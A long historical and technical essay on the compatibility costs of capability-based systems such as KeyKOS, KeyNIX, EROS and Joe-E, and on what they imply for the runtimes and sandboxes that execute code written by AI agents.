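# Compatibility costs in capability systems and in the runtimes that execute AI agents' code

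## Capabilities, existing programs and the runtimes that execute agent code

A capability system is an operating system, programming language or runtime in which a program can use only the files, network connections and functions that someone has given it. On Windows, macOS and Linux, by contrast, an ordinary program starts with nearly all the access of the person who launched it. Computer scientists have built capability systems since the 1960s, mostly for security, but few of them have had many users.

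A language-model agent is a program in which a model chooses the next action, and one common action is to write and run a short piece of code. Developers want to limit what that code can access. Several agent code runtimes, the environments in which the code runs, now start from the old capability principle that a program has no access to anything until it is given access.

People often attribute the poor uptake of older capability systems to incompatibility with existing software. Programs and libraries written for ordinary systems assume wide access and break without it. If that explanation is right, agent runtimes may face the same problem, because the code that models write depends on the same libraries.

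### Two ways to copy a file

Two Unix commands show the difference between the two kinds of system. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, compare `cp foo.txt bar.txt` with `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Both copy the first file into the second. With `cp`, the shell passes two strings to the program, and the program opens the files that have those names. The user might type any names at all, so `cp` needs standing permission to read and write everything the user can reach. With `cat`, the shell opens the two files itself and passes them on already open, as what Unix calls file descriptors. `cat` needs the right to read one file and write the other. (Unix gives `cat` the user's full access anyway, but `cat` would do this job just as well without it.)

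An open file passed along in this way is close to a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. "Unforgeable" means that a program cannot get one by guessing a number or spelling out a path. It has to receive one or derive one from another it already holds. File descriptors fall a little short of this ideal. *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes a capability extension to the FreeBSD operating system and points out that even a read-only descriptor lets a program operate on the file's metadata, for example by changing its permissions. The extension wraps each descriptor in a list of about 60 possible rights, so that a program can receive only the right to read.

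`cp` relies on ambient authority, which is access that a program has merely by running as a certain user or process. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". A program that calls Unix's `open()` supplies a path but no credential, and whether the call succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

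In Linux, a "capability" is one of a fixed set of flags that divide up the system administrator's powers. Miller and colleagues note that one of these flags lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. That is nearly the opposite of a capability in a capability system, which can be a reference to a single file.

### The cost of existing software

Much software works like `cp`, which receives names and looks up what they refer to. Compatibility cost is the work, lost function or lost speed that people incur when they use such software on a system that does not give it the access it assumes. Builders of capability systems have dealt with this cost in four ways.

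Capability systems can run existing programs unchanged through a compatibility layer, which is software that imitates an older system's interface. KeyKOS, a capability operating system that supported commercial applications from 1983, could run IBM's older CMS environment, and *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, reports that most software development on KeyKOS took place there. Emulation is attractive because, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) observe, anyone who imposes a new security policy on existing code will probably have to preserve every interface its programmer was using. The drawback is that a program inside the layer can once more open any path the layer contains.

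Designers of a capability system can tame existing libraries, which means reviewing each one and hiding or wrapping every part that would give code authority that nobody handed to it. The Python library pandas, which works with tables of data, shows why this takes effort. Its function `read_csv` accepts an open file, which is harmless. It also accepts a string, which may be a path on the disk or a web address, so this one function can reach both the file system and the network. A tamed `read_csv` would accept open files and refuse strings, and the reviewer would have to go through the rest of the library in the same way. Caja, a capability subset of JavaScript, needed this kind of review for the objects that a browser supplies.

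Developers can port an existing program, which usually means changing it to open what it needs at the start and then give up its ambient authority. Watson and colleagues did this for `tcpdump`, a tool that prints network traffic, in around ten lines, but the change broke its lookups of internet names. The system library that handles these lookups opens a configuration file when the first one happens, and by then `tcpdump` had given up its right to open files. A programmer reading the source of `tcpdump` would not have found this dependency, because it was in the library. Switching to a different lookup library, which passes each query to a separate local process, fixed the problem. Watson and colleagues regard such delayed setup as a general difficulty with layered software, in which many components prepare only when they are needed.

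They can also omit what does not fit. In the 2005 paper, Miller and colleagues use the card game Solitaire as an example. An ordinary Solitaire application runs with all of the player's access and could delete any of the player's files. If the game runs instead as an applet, a small program that a browser confines almost completely, it cannot offer to save the score in a file the player picks.

These remedies differ in who does the work. The system's builders write the emulation, reviewers tame the libraries, and the program's maintainers port it. Omission takes the builders very little work, but users go without whatever is omitted.

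### A script that totals sales

Suppose that someone asks an agent for sales by month, and wants the result sent to the company's reporting service. The model writes this:

```python
import os
import pandas as pd
import requests

API_URL = "..."   # address of the reporting service

sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv", parse_dates=["date"])
month = sales["date"].dt.strftime("%Y-%m")
totals = sales.groupby(month)["amount"].sum()

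requests.post(API_URL, json=totals.to_dict(),
              headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + os.environ["API_TOKEN"]})
```

On the laptop of someone who works with data this would probably run at the first attempt. It depends on five things already being in place:

- An interpreter. The script needs the standard Python interpreter, or one close enough to it to run pandas and the `requests` library.
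- A compiled library. pandas, and the numerical library NumPy beneath it, contain compiled extensions: parts in languages such as C, which developers must build separately for each platform.
- A file. `read_csv` receives the string `"sales.csv"` and looks for that name in the current directory, just as `cp` would.
- A network connection. `requests.post` looks up the service's address, opens a connection and checks the server's certificate against a list of trusted authorities. That list is itself a file, which the script never mentions.
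- A credential. The access token sits in an environment variable, where every library in the same process can read it too.

Some of these are easy to convert to the capability style. The host could open `sales.csv` and pass the open file to the script, and `read_csv` would accept it. For the last two items, the host could offer a host function, which is a function that the surrounding application exposes to sandboxed code. For example, a function called `post_totals` could attach the token and send the figures to the one permitted address, so the script would never hold the token. pandas is harder because, whatever access the host grants, it can't run on a platform for which nobody has built its compiled parts.

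### Three families of runtime

Developers who want to run the script without trusting it can choose among restricted interpreters, WebAssembly, and containers or microVMs. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (June 2026), Simon Willison, who develops the data tool Datasette, asks for limits on memory and processor time, strict control over files and network, host functions, good maintenance, and a sandbox that installs like any other Python package. He does not ask for pandas or any other third-party library inside the sandbox. That is reasonable for the small jobs he has in mind, such as reshaping fetched data before it goes into a database, but an analyst with the sales script would have different requirements.

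A restricted interpreter is a new implementation of part of a language, with no built-in access to anything outside it. One example is Monty, a Python interpreter written in Rust to run code that language models produce. According to its documentation, sandboxed code can reach files, environment variables and the network only through functions and directories that the host explicitly provides. Monty also lacks large parts of standard Python. Willison (2026), in *pydantic-monty investigation*, a review he had a coding agent carry out, reports that code that uses a missing feature generally gets a clean, structured error. The sales script would get one at `import pandas`, before it tried to reach any files or the network.

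WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose modules can reach outside their own memory only through functions the host supplies. It has no built-in files, clocks or sockets. W3C's *WebAssembly JavaScript Interface* explains that the core specification deliberately omits how programs interact with their surroundings and defines only an abstract interface to the host. A host can provide system access through WASI, a standard set of system functions. According to WASI's *Security* page, a module starts with no access to the outside world. In the first version of WASI, the host hands over open files and directories at startup. In the second, files, network, environment variables, clocks and randomness are each accessed through separate imports, which anyone can inspect in the compiled program before running it. WASI's design principles aim to rule out requests for a resource by name alone,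 which `cp` relies on.

Under the second version of WASI, a program had to pass a network handle into each call that opened a connection. The third version removes this requirement, which gives programmers a more familiar interface, but the host still decides whether the component gets network access. By the 2003 definition, this looks like a small amount of ambient authority inside the component, since the code uses the network without selecting the authority that permits it.

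WebAssembly reaches Python mainly through Pyodide, the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly and run inside a JavaScript host. A script in Pyodide starts with a private file system in memory, so `sales.csv` is absent until the host puts it there. Pandas also needs a special build. Python code in Pyodide can call JavaScript objects that the host exposes, so how tightly the script is confined depends on the host. WASI's restrictions also depend on the host. Node.js, a widely used JavaScript runtime, offers WASI's capability features, but according to its documentation they do not form a security model there, because code can escape the file restrictions in various ways.

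Containers and microVMs confine a whole operating-system environment. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files, process numbers and network interfaces. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, made to start quickly and run one workload. Both block the script's access to the host's processes and files, except for files the operator copies or mounts inside, and a microVM also isolates it from the host's kernel. Container tools commonly connect a new container to the network by default, but a microVM has a network only if the operator attaches one. Ordinary Linux software, including pandas, runs in either. Once the operator has added the file and the token and provided network access, the sales script runs as written.

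Neither is in itself a capability system. Inside the container, the script opens `sales.csv` by name and can open any other path that its user account permits. Its authority is still ambient, though it covers fewer resources. An operator who mounts a single file and permits a single address comes close to what a capability system would grant the script as a whole. But every library in the container shares those grants, so a malicious release of pandas could read the token and send the sales figures wherever the network allows. Pyodide has the same limitation, since all the Python packages in it run in one interpreter. In a capability language, the script could pass pandas the file without giving it access to the token or the connection. The designers of KeyKOS wanted this finer control. Rajunas and colleagues treated complete isolation as the easy case and aimed for "controlled sharing".

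Some sandboxes combine these families. Willison's own sandbox is MicroPython, a small Python interpreter with a reduced standard library, compiled to WebAssembly. *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* describes how Willison ran Monty inside Pyodide, one Python interpreter within another. Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks access to files and the network until the user grants it, does not fit neatly into any of the three families, and it can host Pyodide.

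### Was compatibility the cause?

Operating-system capabilities had not been widely deployed when Watson and colleagues surveyed the field. Compatibility is a plausible reason, but not the only one. In their 2003 paper, Miller and colleagues blame false beliefs, such as the belief that a capability system can never withdraw access once granted, and report that researchers cited these beliefs as reasons to avoid capabilities. Speed may also have mattered. Capability research had become tied to microkernels, which move much of an operating system into separate processes, and commercial vendors largely rejected microkernels in favour of faster designs.

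Watson and colleagues themselves name programmability as the largest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. A programmer who splits an application into isolated parts has to make those parts exchange messages, which makes the application harder to write, debug and maintain. This problem is distinct from compatibility because it would also affect a program written from scratch for the new system, so even perfect emulation of every old program would not remove it.

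So it is still unclear whether compatibility problems were the reason systems such as KeyKOS and Caja did not spread. It is also unclear whether the same is happening to runtimes for agent code, with developers abandoning strict runtimes for containers or granting so much access that few of the restrictions remain. A model can now rewrite the sales script in seconds to suit a particular runtime, and computing the totals takes only a loop and a dictionary. But models learn to program from existing code, much of which imports pandas and opens files by name.

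## KeyKOS and the emulation of older operating systems

KeyKOS could run software its customers already had, which makes it harder to argue that incompatibility kept capability systems from spreading. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Hardy and colleagues, lists five older systems that ran on KeyKOS: Unix, IBM's VM/370, part of IBM's mainframe system MVS, and two smaller systems called EDX and RPS.

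Tymshare, which sold time on its computers to many customers at once, began work on KeyKOS in 1975. Emulation was part of the plan from early on, as Tymshare wanted to run several copies of several operating systems on one machine, around the clock, for customers who did not trust each other.

### Keys, domains and keepers

The KeyKOS kernel, the part with full control of the hardware, was small. Its later version had about 20,000 lines of C and no code for handling users, file names or directories. The designers called capabilities "keys". A program uses a key by sending messages to the object that the key refers to, and can pass the key to another program.

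In KeyKOS, a program runs in a domain, roughly what other systems call a process. The domain contains the program's processor registers, sixteen slots for keys, and a special slot for the key to the program's memory. That memory is a segment, a collection of pages. Segments also serve as files, since memory and disk are the same to a program. Every few minutes the kernel saves the state of the whole machine, including running programs.

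Emulation relies on keepers. A domain's keeper is a second domain that runs an ordinary program. The kernel sends it a message whenever the first domain's program does something the kernel does not handle itself, such as dividing by zero or making a system call. The message carries the stopped program's registers, a key to its domain and another key that restarts it. The keeper can end the program, or supply an answer and let it continue. Rajunas and colleagues point out that this is enough to imitate the interface of a traditional operating system. For example, a Unix program requests a file by executing a trap instruction, which normally transfers control to the Unix kernel. On KeyKOS, the same instruction sends the request to a keeper, which supplies the answer the program would have received from Unix and lets it continue.

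IBM's VM/370 was convenient to support because it already had two layers. A control program, CP, gave each user a simulated machine, and an interactive system called CMS ran inside it. Ann Hardy was a vice-president at Tymshare and later president of the company that sold KeyKOS. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ann Hardy* (2016), she describes how Tymshare replaced CP with KeyKOS and left CMS on top. One customer, a credit-card processor, used the combination to record each transaction at two computer centres as it arrived. Hardy says the move was easy for this customer because it had already been using CMS.

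### How a Unix process ran on KeyKOS

The best-documented emulation is KeyNIX, a prototype Unix. Key Logic, the company formed to take over KeyKOS, began the project in July 1990. One developer wrote KeyNIX in six months without consulting the Unix source code, basing it partly on an earlier port of Minix, a small Unix-like system. It was written for the Omron Luna/88K, a workstation whose own operating system was a Berkeley Unix based on the Mach 2.5 kernel. Key Logic wanted to run Omron users' existing programs without recompiling them, and to find out how far it could split Unix into separate domains before speed suffered.

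In KeyNIX, each Unix process is a KeyKOS domain with a segment as its memory. The domain's keeper, called the UNIX Keeper, does the work of a Unix kernel, and every process has its own copy of it. The copies share one segment that contains two tables. The process table describes each process's memory, open files, signal settings and related processes. The open file table records each open file's size, how many processes have it open, and where its data is.

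Take the `cp` command again, and suppose it opens `/docs/foo.txt`:

1. `cp` executes the same trap instruction as it would on any Berkeley Unix, with the path as a string.
2. The KeyKOS kernel stops the domain and sends its registers to the UNIX Keeper.
3. The keeper holds a key to the root of the KeyNIX file system and sends a message there. Each file and directory has an inode, the record in which Unix keeps its details, and in KeyNIX every inode is a domain of its own. The request passes from one inode to the next until the keeper gets back a key to the segment with the file's contents.
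4. The keeper maps that segment into its own memory, adds an entry to the open file table and restarts `cp`.

`cp` ends up with an ordinary Unix file descriptor. It never receives the KeyKOS key to the file, which stays with the keeper.

Unix programs start other programs in two steps. `fork` duplicates the running process, and `exec` then usually replaces the program in the duplicate. For `fork`, KeyNIX copies all of the process's memory and duplicates its keeper. For `exec`, the keeper builds a new segment and copies the program file into it.

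Signals were the hardest part. A signal can reach a Unix process at any moment, as when a user presses Ctrl-C to interrupt it, but a KeyKOS domain handles one message at a time. A keeper that waited for terminal input could not receive a signal until somebody typed. The developer therefore placed a small queue domain between the keeper and each slow device. The keeper gave its request to the queue, stayed free to receive signals, and got a message when the work was done. A pipe, which feeds one program's output to another, has a keeper at each end and so needed two queues.

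Bomberger and colleagues later decided that KeyNIX's pipes had not needed queues. Unix does not guarantee when a signal will arrive, so a correct program cannot rely on a signal to interrupt a system call. The queues made KeyNIX slower and more complex in order to reproduce behaviour that no correct program needed. An emulator's author will often have to decide whether to reproduce such behaviour, since it is hard to know which accidental features of the old system some program depends on.

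### What did not run

Bomberger and colleagues call KeyNIX 99% compatible with Omron's Berkeley Unix, without explaining how they arrived at the figure. They announce four significant incompatibilities with Mach 2.5 and then list five:

- Programs compiled for Mach 2.5 begin by setting up ports, which are Mach's channels for communication. KeyNIX has no ports, so these programs do not run.
- KeyNIX does not implement the trap instructions by which programs use ports.
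- Under Mach, `fork` sets up ports again in the new process. KeyNIX omits this.
- `sbrk`, which enlarges or shrinks a program's memory, is a library routine in Mach 2.5 and relies on Mach's own memory functions.
- A program on KeyNIX can overwrite its own instructions, which matters only if it has a bug.

Programs built for Mach 2.5 needed relinking with new start-up code and new versions of `fork` and `sbrk`, but not recompiling.

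The omissions from Berkeley Unix itself were probably more serious for a buyer. KeyNIX had no networking, and its developer implemented only the system calls that the X Window System, a command shell, `ls` and similar tools required. Some of these calls did only the minimum those tools needed. For example, the call that reports how much processor time a program has used always returned fixed values, which was enough for a shell that made the call but did not depend on the answer.

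Within these limits the emulation worked well. It ran the graphical desktop, compilers, shells and file utilities as unmodified binaries that Key Logic had copied from the Berkeley system. So one person could get an existing desktop running in half a year, but the remaining system calls might have taken much longer. Bomberger and colleagues thought that a commercial Unix would probably also have to accept file systems written for the standard Unix interface, and that this would make it much less reliable.

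### KeyNIX against Mach 2.5

Bomberger and colleagues compared KeyNIX with Omron's Mach 2.5 system on the Luna/88K. In the last column, a figure above 1 means KeyNIX was faster.

| Operation | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the process's own number (`getpid`) | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second | 0.4 |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second | 0.26 |
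| `fork`, then exit | 64 per second | 10 per second | 6.4 |
| `exec` | 151 per second | 12 per second | 11.6 |
| Grow and shrink memory by 4,096 bytes (`sbrk`) | 2,564 per second | 181 per second | 14 |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.588 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second | 0.56 |
| Write and read a 1 MB file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds | 6.5 |

(The relative speeds are the published ones. For `exec`, the published rates would give 12.6.)

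The `getpid` result is the clearest example of compatibility itself slowing KeyNIX. The call does almost nothing, so nearly all of its time is spent switching from the program to the keeper and back. Mach 3 avoided such switches by placing some Unix functions in the program's own memory. KeyNIX could have done the same, but the developer had kept each program's memory bit-for-bit identical to what it would be under Berkeley Unix so that existing binaries would run.

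The slow `open` had a different cause. Every inode was a separate domain, so looking up a path added four domain switches to a loop that Unix runs constantly. Key Logic had tried this design partly to find the point at which further splitting was no longer worthwhile, and Bomberger and colleagues proposed putting all of a file system's directories and inodes into one domain instead. The signal queues account for most of the performance loss in pipes.

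KeyNIX was much faster where Unix operations matched operations that KeyKOS did with little work, such as creating domains and rearranging segments. It was faster at `fork` even though it copied all of a program's memory each time. The disk result came from the kernel's storage design. When a KeyKOS program writes to a file, it changes pages in memory, and the kernel writes them to disk later in efficient batches. The time rose only to 4.4 seconds when one of the periodic saves ran during the test.

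The system's own developers took these measurements on one machine, compared KeyKOS with one competitor, and did not time any complete application. Bomberger and colleagues say that a serious evaluation would need more careful analysis. Their remark that someone using an editor and shell scripts would notice no significant difference is an impression. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that emulation on KeyKOS was inherently slow.

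The claims for KeyKOS on mainframes were bolder. Norman Hardy (1985) writes in *KeyKOS Architecture*, which Key Logic was still revising in 1990, that performance "consistently meets or exceeds" that of the native operating systems and that behaviour is identical. KeyNIX's slower `open` and its list of incompatibilities show that this claim was too strong for Unix. Ann Hardy, his former wife, told the Computer History Museum that applications under CMS ran at least five times faster on KeyKOS than on CP, but she was speaking from memory about a product she had sold.

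### Old programs keep their old authority

The KeyKOS kernel guarantees that `cp` can use only the keys it holds. But its keeper holds a key to the root of the entire KeyNIX file system and looks up any path that `cp` gives it. Within KeyNIX, `cp` therefore has ambient authority again, limited at most by the permissions that would apply on an ordinary Unix machine.

KeyKOS still separated one emulated system from another. Two Tymshare customers could each have their own CMS, and neither would hold a key to anything in the other's. Linux in a microVM gives an agent's script a similar boundary.

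Old software also became more reliable. Since each Unix process had its own keeper, a fault that crashed one keeper was supposed to leave other processes running. At the UNIFORUM trade show in 1990, Key Logic unplugged its Unix machine for any visitor who asked. Within 30 seconds of power returning, the machine was running again with all its windows in place. This recovery probably impressed Unix users more than capabilities did, and it required no changes to their code.

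Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote the KeyKOS paper and later developed its successor, EROS, wrote in a 1999 exchange with Linux developers that people had to choose between secure collaboration and running applications for POSIX, the standard Unix interface: "Pick one, because you cannot do both." Secure collaboration here means that programs that do not trust each other can still exchange specific rights, such as access to a single file. Programs written for POSIX exchange names instead, as when the shell passes file names to `cp`.

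The system's builders could soften this choice by giving each old program its own small environment, with a keeper whose root directory contains only the files for the current task. Plash, a tool for Linux, worked roughly like this. According to *Capability security systems under Linux*, a comment on the technology site Slashdot, Plash started programs with no access and supplied a modified C library that turned their file requests into messages to objects Plash had provided. Unmodified programs could then run with much less authority. But somebody still has to decide what each environment should contain, and a program that needs another file partway through will fail or have to ask for it.

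### Tymshare, McDonnell Douglas and Key Logic

KeyKOS went into production in January 1983 under its original name, Gnosis. According to a life story of Norman Hardy on the memorial site ForeverMissed, the name stood for "Great New Operating System in the Sky". Ann Hardy recalls that by then Tymshare had turned its attention to buying other companies. The developers had little time to improve Gnosis, and Tymshare's sales staff did not sell operating systems.

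McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft manufacturer, bought Tymshare in 1984. Ann Hardy says that the new owners did not want a woman as a vice-president and assigned a man to make sure she left. By her account, they suggested that she take Gnosis and its developers with her, telling her that they did not need it. Key Logic began in 1985 with the rights to the software and no money from McDonnell Douglas.

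Amdahl, whose founder wanted an alternative to IBM's operating systems for his IBM-compatible mainframes, provided the first funding. Key Logic made one large sale, to the computer manufacturer Sperry, and licensed KeyKOS to ANZ Bank in Australia, a company in Japan and a few others. It began rewriting the kernel in C in 1988 and had the new version running on the Omron workstation in 1990. Then a recession made sales very difficult, and Ann Hardy and her colleagues gave up the company. The nanokernel paper, published after KeyKOS had been in production use for nine years, listed an e-mail address for Norman Hardy at a different company, Xanadu.

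### Explaining the decline

Incompatibility is a poor explanation for KeyKOS's commercial failure on mainframes. CMS ran on KeyKOS, and Ann Hardy says this let Key Logic sell to companies that used CMS. She does not mention missing software among her reasons for the company's failure.

She gives two main reasons. The first is that few buyers thought they needed a secure operating system. When departments began buying minicomputers, people assumed that only trusted colleagues would use them, and later they assumed that a personal computer on their own desk needed no protection. A banker told her that it was cheaper to charge customers a little more and cover the losses than to secure the system. The second is that companies hesitated to depend on a start-up for something as basic as an operating system. Sperry had to be able to maintain KeyKOS itself, so a Key Logic engineer spent about six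 months there teaching its staff how.

The shift to smaller machines also hurt Key Logic more directly. KeyKOS needed hardware with protected memory and paging, which early minicomputers lacked, so it mostly could not run on the machines customers were moving to from mainframes. Management may have made things worse. The board brought in a new chief executive who, by Ann Hardy's account, spent a million dollars in six months before the board dismissed him.

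Her testimony has limits, because she was recalling, about 25 years later, the failure of a company she had led, and sellers more readily remember a bad market than a product's shortcomings. But her claim that buyers feared start-ups is plausible whatever the merits of KeyKOS, and the change of ownership and the recession would have hurt any small software company.

Compatibility could still have mattered because Key Logic's coverage was incomplete. It supported only part of MVS, so mainframe customers who depended on the rest could not simply switch. On workstations it had KeyNIX, a six-month prototype without networking, while manufacturers such as Omron already supplied a more complete Unix. A buyer in 1990 could reasonably have rejected KeyNIX as unfinished. But the recession came that same year, so it is hard to say whether a finished KeyNIX would have sold.

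A customer who moved CMS to KeyKOS got better reliability and stronger isolation from other customers, but the programs within each customer's environment had as much authority as before. To get the finer control that set KeyKOS apart, the customer would have had to write new programs for it, in unfamiliar terms that, as Rajunas and colleagues acknowledge, confused newcomers. Emulation made KeyKOS easier to adopt but, for many customers, removed part of the reason to adopt it. This is an inference from the design, and nobody involved seems to have said that emulation lost Key Logic a sale.

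The available evidence does not establish how much incompatibility contributed to KeyKOS's decline. The papers by Norman Hardy, Charlie Landau, Bill Frantz and their colleagues explain how KeyKOS worked, but not why so few people bought it. The most useful evidence would come from companies that considered KeyKOS and turned it down. Based on the evidence available, ownership, timing and the difficulty of selling an operating system explain more of the decline than incompatibility does.

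### Existing programs on EROS

EROS inherited the design of KeyKOS and the problem of old software. In *On Compatibility*, a message to developers discussing a new system for GNU software, Shapiro (2005) separates two issues. GNU's developers did not want to abandon a large body of code that depended on POSIX, and users had applications of their own and would need help to move. Shapiro writes that he had long feared that a system like EROS would never succeed, because changing so much code was infeasible. This is the strongest statement of the compatibility explanation from anyone connected with KeyKOS, although it concerns the prospects of EROS, not the history of Key Logic.

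For everyday use, Shapiro proposed the same approach as KeyKOS, which was to run POSIX programs in an environment inside the capability system. In the 1999 exchange, he said that this "compatibility box" worked surprisingly well and that people could do most of their daily work in it, especially if it ran about as fast as a real POSIX system. When someone suggested that a fully compatible POSIX environment was possible on a system like EROS, Shapiro agreed and cited the one on KeyKOS as proof.

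Programs that handle requests from strangers would gain more from a native version that used capabilities directly. Another participant in the 2005 discussion doubted that this was practical for a web server, because POSIX and the new system would meet its needs in such different ways. Shapiro (2005) replied that Ben Laurie had looked into moving the Apache web server to EROS and had found that Apache's structure would make the work surprisingly straightforward. This was only an assessment, and Shapiro added that they would probably have to attempt the port to find out. The alternative was to leave Apache in its own POSIX box, but he expected that a separate box for every program would add a lot of overhead.

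## Making existing libraries safe for capability languages, from Joe-E to Caja

A POSIX box on KeyKOS or EROS confined an old program only as a whole. Designers of capability languages wanted to control the parts of a program separately, by making every capability a reference to an object. But almost every useful program calls a standard library, and the libraries of mainstream languages let any code open files and connections, so someone must first tame the library by restricting that access.

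*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) presents E, a capability language for programs spread over several machines. E programs could use Java's libraries, subject to a "taming database" that recorded which parts were allowed. Few new languages win many users, because programmers already have experience and code in the old ones, so *Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) presents a subset of Java instead. Every Joe-E program is a Java program that also passes a verifier, which flags violations in the programmer's editor much as a compiler flags errors. The standard Java compiler and runtime then compile and run it.

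### Java's File class

In Java, `new File("sales.csv")` creates an object that represents the file of that name. Any code in the program can call this constructor with any path and then read, overwrite or delete the file. This is the `cp` problem within a single program, so Joe-E hides the constructor.

That is not enough, because some methods turn a small permission into a large one. A `File` object should give access to one file or, if it represents a directory, to everything below it. But its `getParentFile()` method returns the directory above, so code that received a single file can call it repeatedly to reach the root of the disk. Joe-E leaves this method out too.

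The constructor `File(dir, child)` was more awkward. It finds a named file within a given directory, which suits a capability language because code that holds a directory can use it to pass on just one of the files inside. But if `dir` is null, Java treats `child` as a path from the root of the disk, so `new File(null, path)` opens anything. Mettler and colleagues could not allow the constructor, and Java had no other constructor that did the same job, so they hid it and supplied a wrapper that checks that `dir` is not null before calling the original.

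The wrapper also has to refuse the name `..`, which on most systems means the directory above. Joe-E's developers wrote a check for this to make the library safe, but it had a hole until version 2.2.3, according to the Joe-E project page. A Java string may contain a null byte, but the C routines that open the file treat a null byte as the end of the name. A name made of two dots and a null byte would not match `..` in a check written in Java, but the C routine would read it as `..`.

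An ordinary program loses its habit of finding its own files. A class that totals sales might begin like this in Java:

```java
class SalesReport {
    private final File sales = new File("sales.csv");
}
```

In Joe-E, the caller has to provide the file:

```java
class SalesReport {
    private final File sales;
    SalesReport(File sales) { this.sales = sales; }
}
```

Many Java programmers already write the second version, under the name "dependency injection", because it lets them test a class with a substitute file. For them the change is small. A library that opens a configuration file several calls deep needs more changes, because every caller in between must now receive the file and pass it along. A program that saves its report beside the input file can no longer look up the directory itself, so its caller must pass in the directory too, which grants more access than the input file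 alone.

### Reviewing a whole library

The Joe-E verifier rejects any program that mentions a class, constructor, method or field outside the tamed subset. If reviewers overlook a class, programs can't use it, but wrongly approving a method can let untrusted code escape its restrictions. Mettler and colleagues checked each method before allowing it and left it out when they were unsure. They describe the subset as small but sufficient for useful programs, and don't say how many classes or methods it contains. Developers who need more can add classes to the database, though they call this "a high-risk process".

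E's database had already shown how easily reviewers make mistakes. In 2002 David Wagner and Dean Tribble examined it as part of their review of the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that Marc Stiegler had built in E. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the review. Mettler and colleagues report that it found a number of methods that broke capability rules and that E had inadvertently allowed. Wagner is one of Joe-E's designers, so this account comes from someone who took part. Tribble also had ties to E, and Miller thanks him for co-authoring earlier papers and for keeping E's development going while Miller wrote his thesis. Sympathetic reviewers had little reason to exaggerate the problems, which makes the finding more credible.

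Mettler and colleagues knew of this precedent and still thought they might have allowed something unsafe. They say that taming is difficult and that this is a substantial weakness of their approach. Better tools might help, because some classes in Java's library would already pass the Joe-E verifier and could safely be allowed automatically. But Mettler and colleagues expected only a relatively small fraction of the classes to pass.

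Joe-E needed wrappers for some useful functions that could not be made safe by hiding methods. Besides files, the wrappers cover reflection, by which a Java program inspects and calls its own classes, and the conversion of text to and from bytes. Java's default conversion depends on the machine's settings, so using it gives a program information about its surroundings that nobody passed to it. Mettler and colleagues wanted to prevent code without capabilities from observing the outside world as well as from changing it.

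The work also has to be repeated when a library adds features. Joe-E's developers issued a new version of their database for Java 6, and they would have had to update it again for each later version of Java before Joe-E programs could use the additions. A tamed library can grow only as fast as people review additions to it, much as Pyodide's central list of packages can grow only as fast as its maintainers build them.

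### Rewriting Java programs for Joe-E

Joe-E differs from existing Java code in its rules for static fields as well as in its tamed library. Java programs often keep caches, settings and shared objects in static fields, which any code that can name the class may be able to reach. Joe-E requires every static field to be constant and to contain only immutable data. Otherwise, two parts of a program that were supposed to be separate could communicate through the field, or one could corrupt data the other relied on.

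Exceptions needed a similar rule. When a Java method fails, it can throw an exception object, which passes up the chain of callers until one catches it. Suppose a method passes a private capability to a helper, and the helper fails and puts the capability inside the exception it throws. If the method does not catch the exception, its own caller receives the capability. Nobody could see this leak by reading the method. Joe-E therefore requires exceptions to be immutable, which stops them from carrying capabilities.

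Joe-E also prohibits `finally`, a keyword that Java programmers use to make sure a file is closed even if an error occurs. The ban prevents an attack in which a malicious caller recurses until it has almost exhausted the stack and then calls the object it wants to damage. The object runs out of stack space halfway through an update, and Java throws an error. Code in the caller's `finally` block would run next and could exploit the half-updated object. Joe-E therefore ensures that no Joe-E code runs after such an error, and programmers have to rewrite each `finally` block as explicit handling of ordinary exceptions. Mettler and colleagues did not find this a serious problem. They thought one of their replacements was arguably better than the original, because a failure while closing a file no longer hid an earlier failure.

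A programmer moving old code to Joe-E would often run into rules like these. Mettler and colleagues say that existing Java code will most likely not be valid Joe-E, and that they did not aim to make it easy to convert. They did convert an open-source HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines, so a port of moderate size was feasible. A parser is a favourable case, though, because it turns text into a data structure and has little need for files or network connections.

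The larger Joe-E example was new software, the Waterken server, which hosts web applications that do not trust each other. It had about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of unrestricted Java. Joe-E and Java code can call each other, so a team can convert an application one piece at a time. But the Java part keeps all its authority and can break the protection of the Joe-E part, so reviewers must still read the Java, nearly a quarter of Waterken's code, as carefully as before.

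Mettler and colleagues thought training was the greatest challenge, since most programmers would not know how to divide a program so that each part needs little authority. They suggested that a specialist might design the modules and let others fill them in. Watson and colleagues came to a similar view of Capsicum.

Java seems to have been hard to tame. *Retrofitting objcaps*, a 2006 message on a mailing list for the programming system Squeak, rates W7, a capability version of Scheme, and Emily, a capability version of OCaml, as much easier to make than Joe-E, although Java is more object-oriented than Scheme or OCaml. One likely reason is the size of Java's standard library.

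Emily came from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, and Stiegler and Miller described it in a 2006 report. It changes some of OCaml's own system files, so its distribution includes modified copies of them. Bull (2007), in *Emily 0.41*, moved it from Windows to OS X and Linux for his own use and found only one incompatibility. On Linux, OCaml's function for reading a file returned no more than 4 kilobytes at a time, so Emily's safe version of `cp` copied only the beginning of a long file. This was an ordinary portability fault, unrelated to capabilities, and adding a loop would fix it. Bull's experience suggests that a capability language can be easy to move between machines, but it doesn't show how much existing OCaml code would have passed Emily's rules.

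### Third-party scripts in a web page

Joe-E's designers could tell programmers to write new code. The designers of Google's Caja had less freedom to do that, because Caja was meant to let websites include scripts that other people had written in JavaScript, a language millions already used casually.

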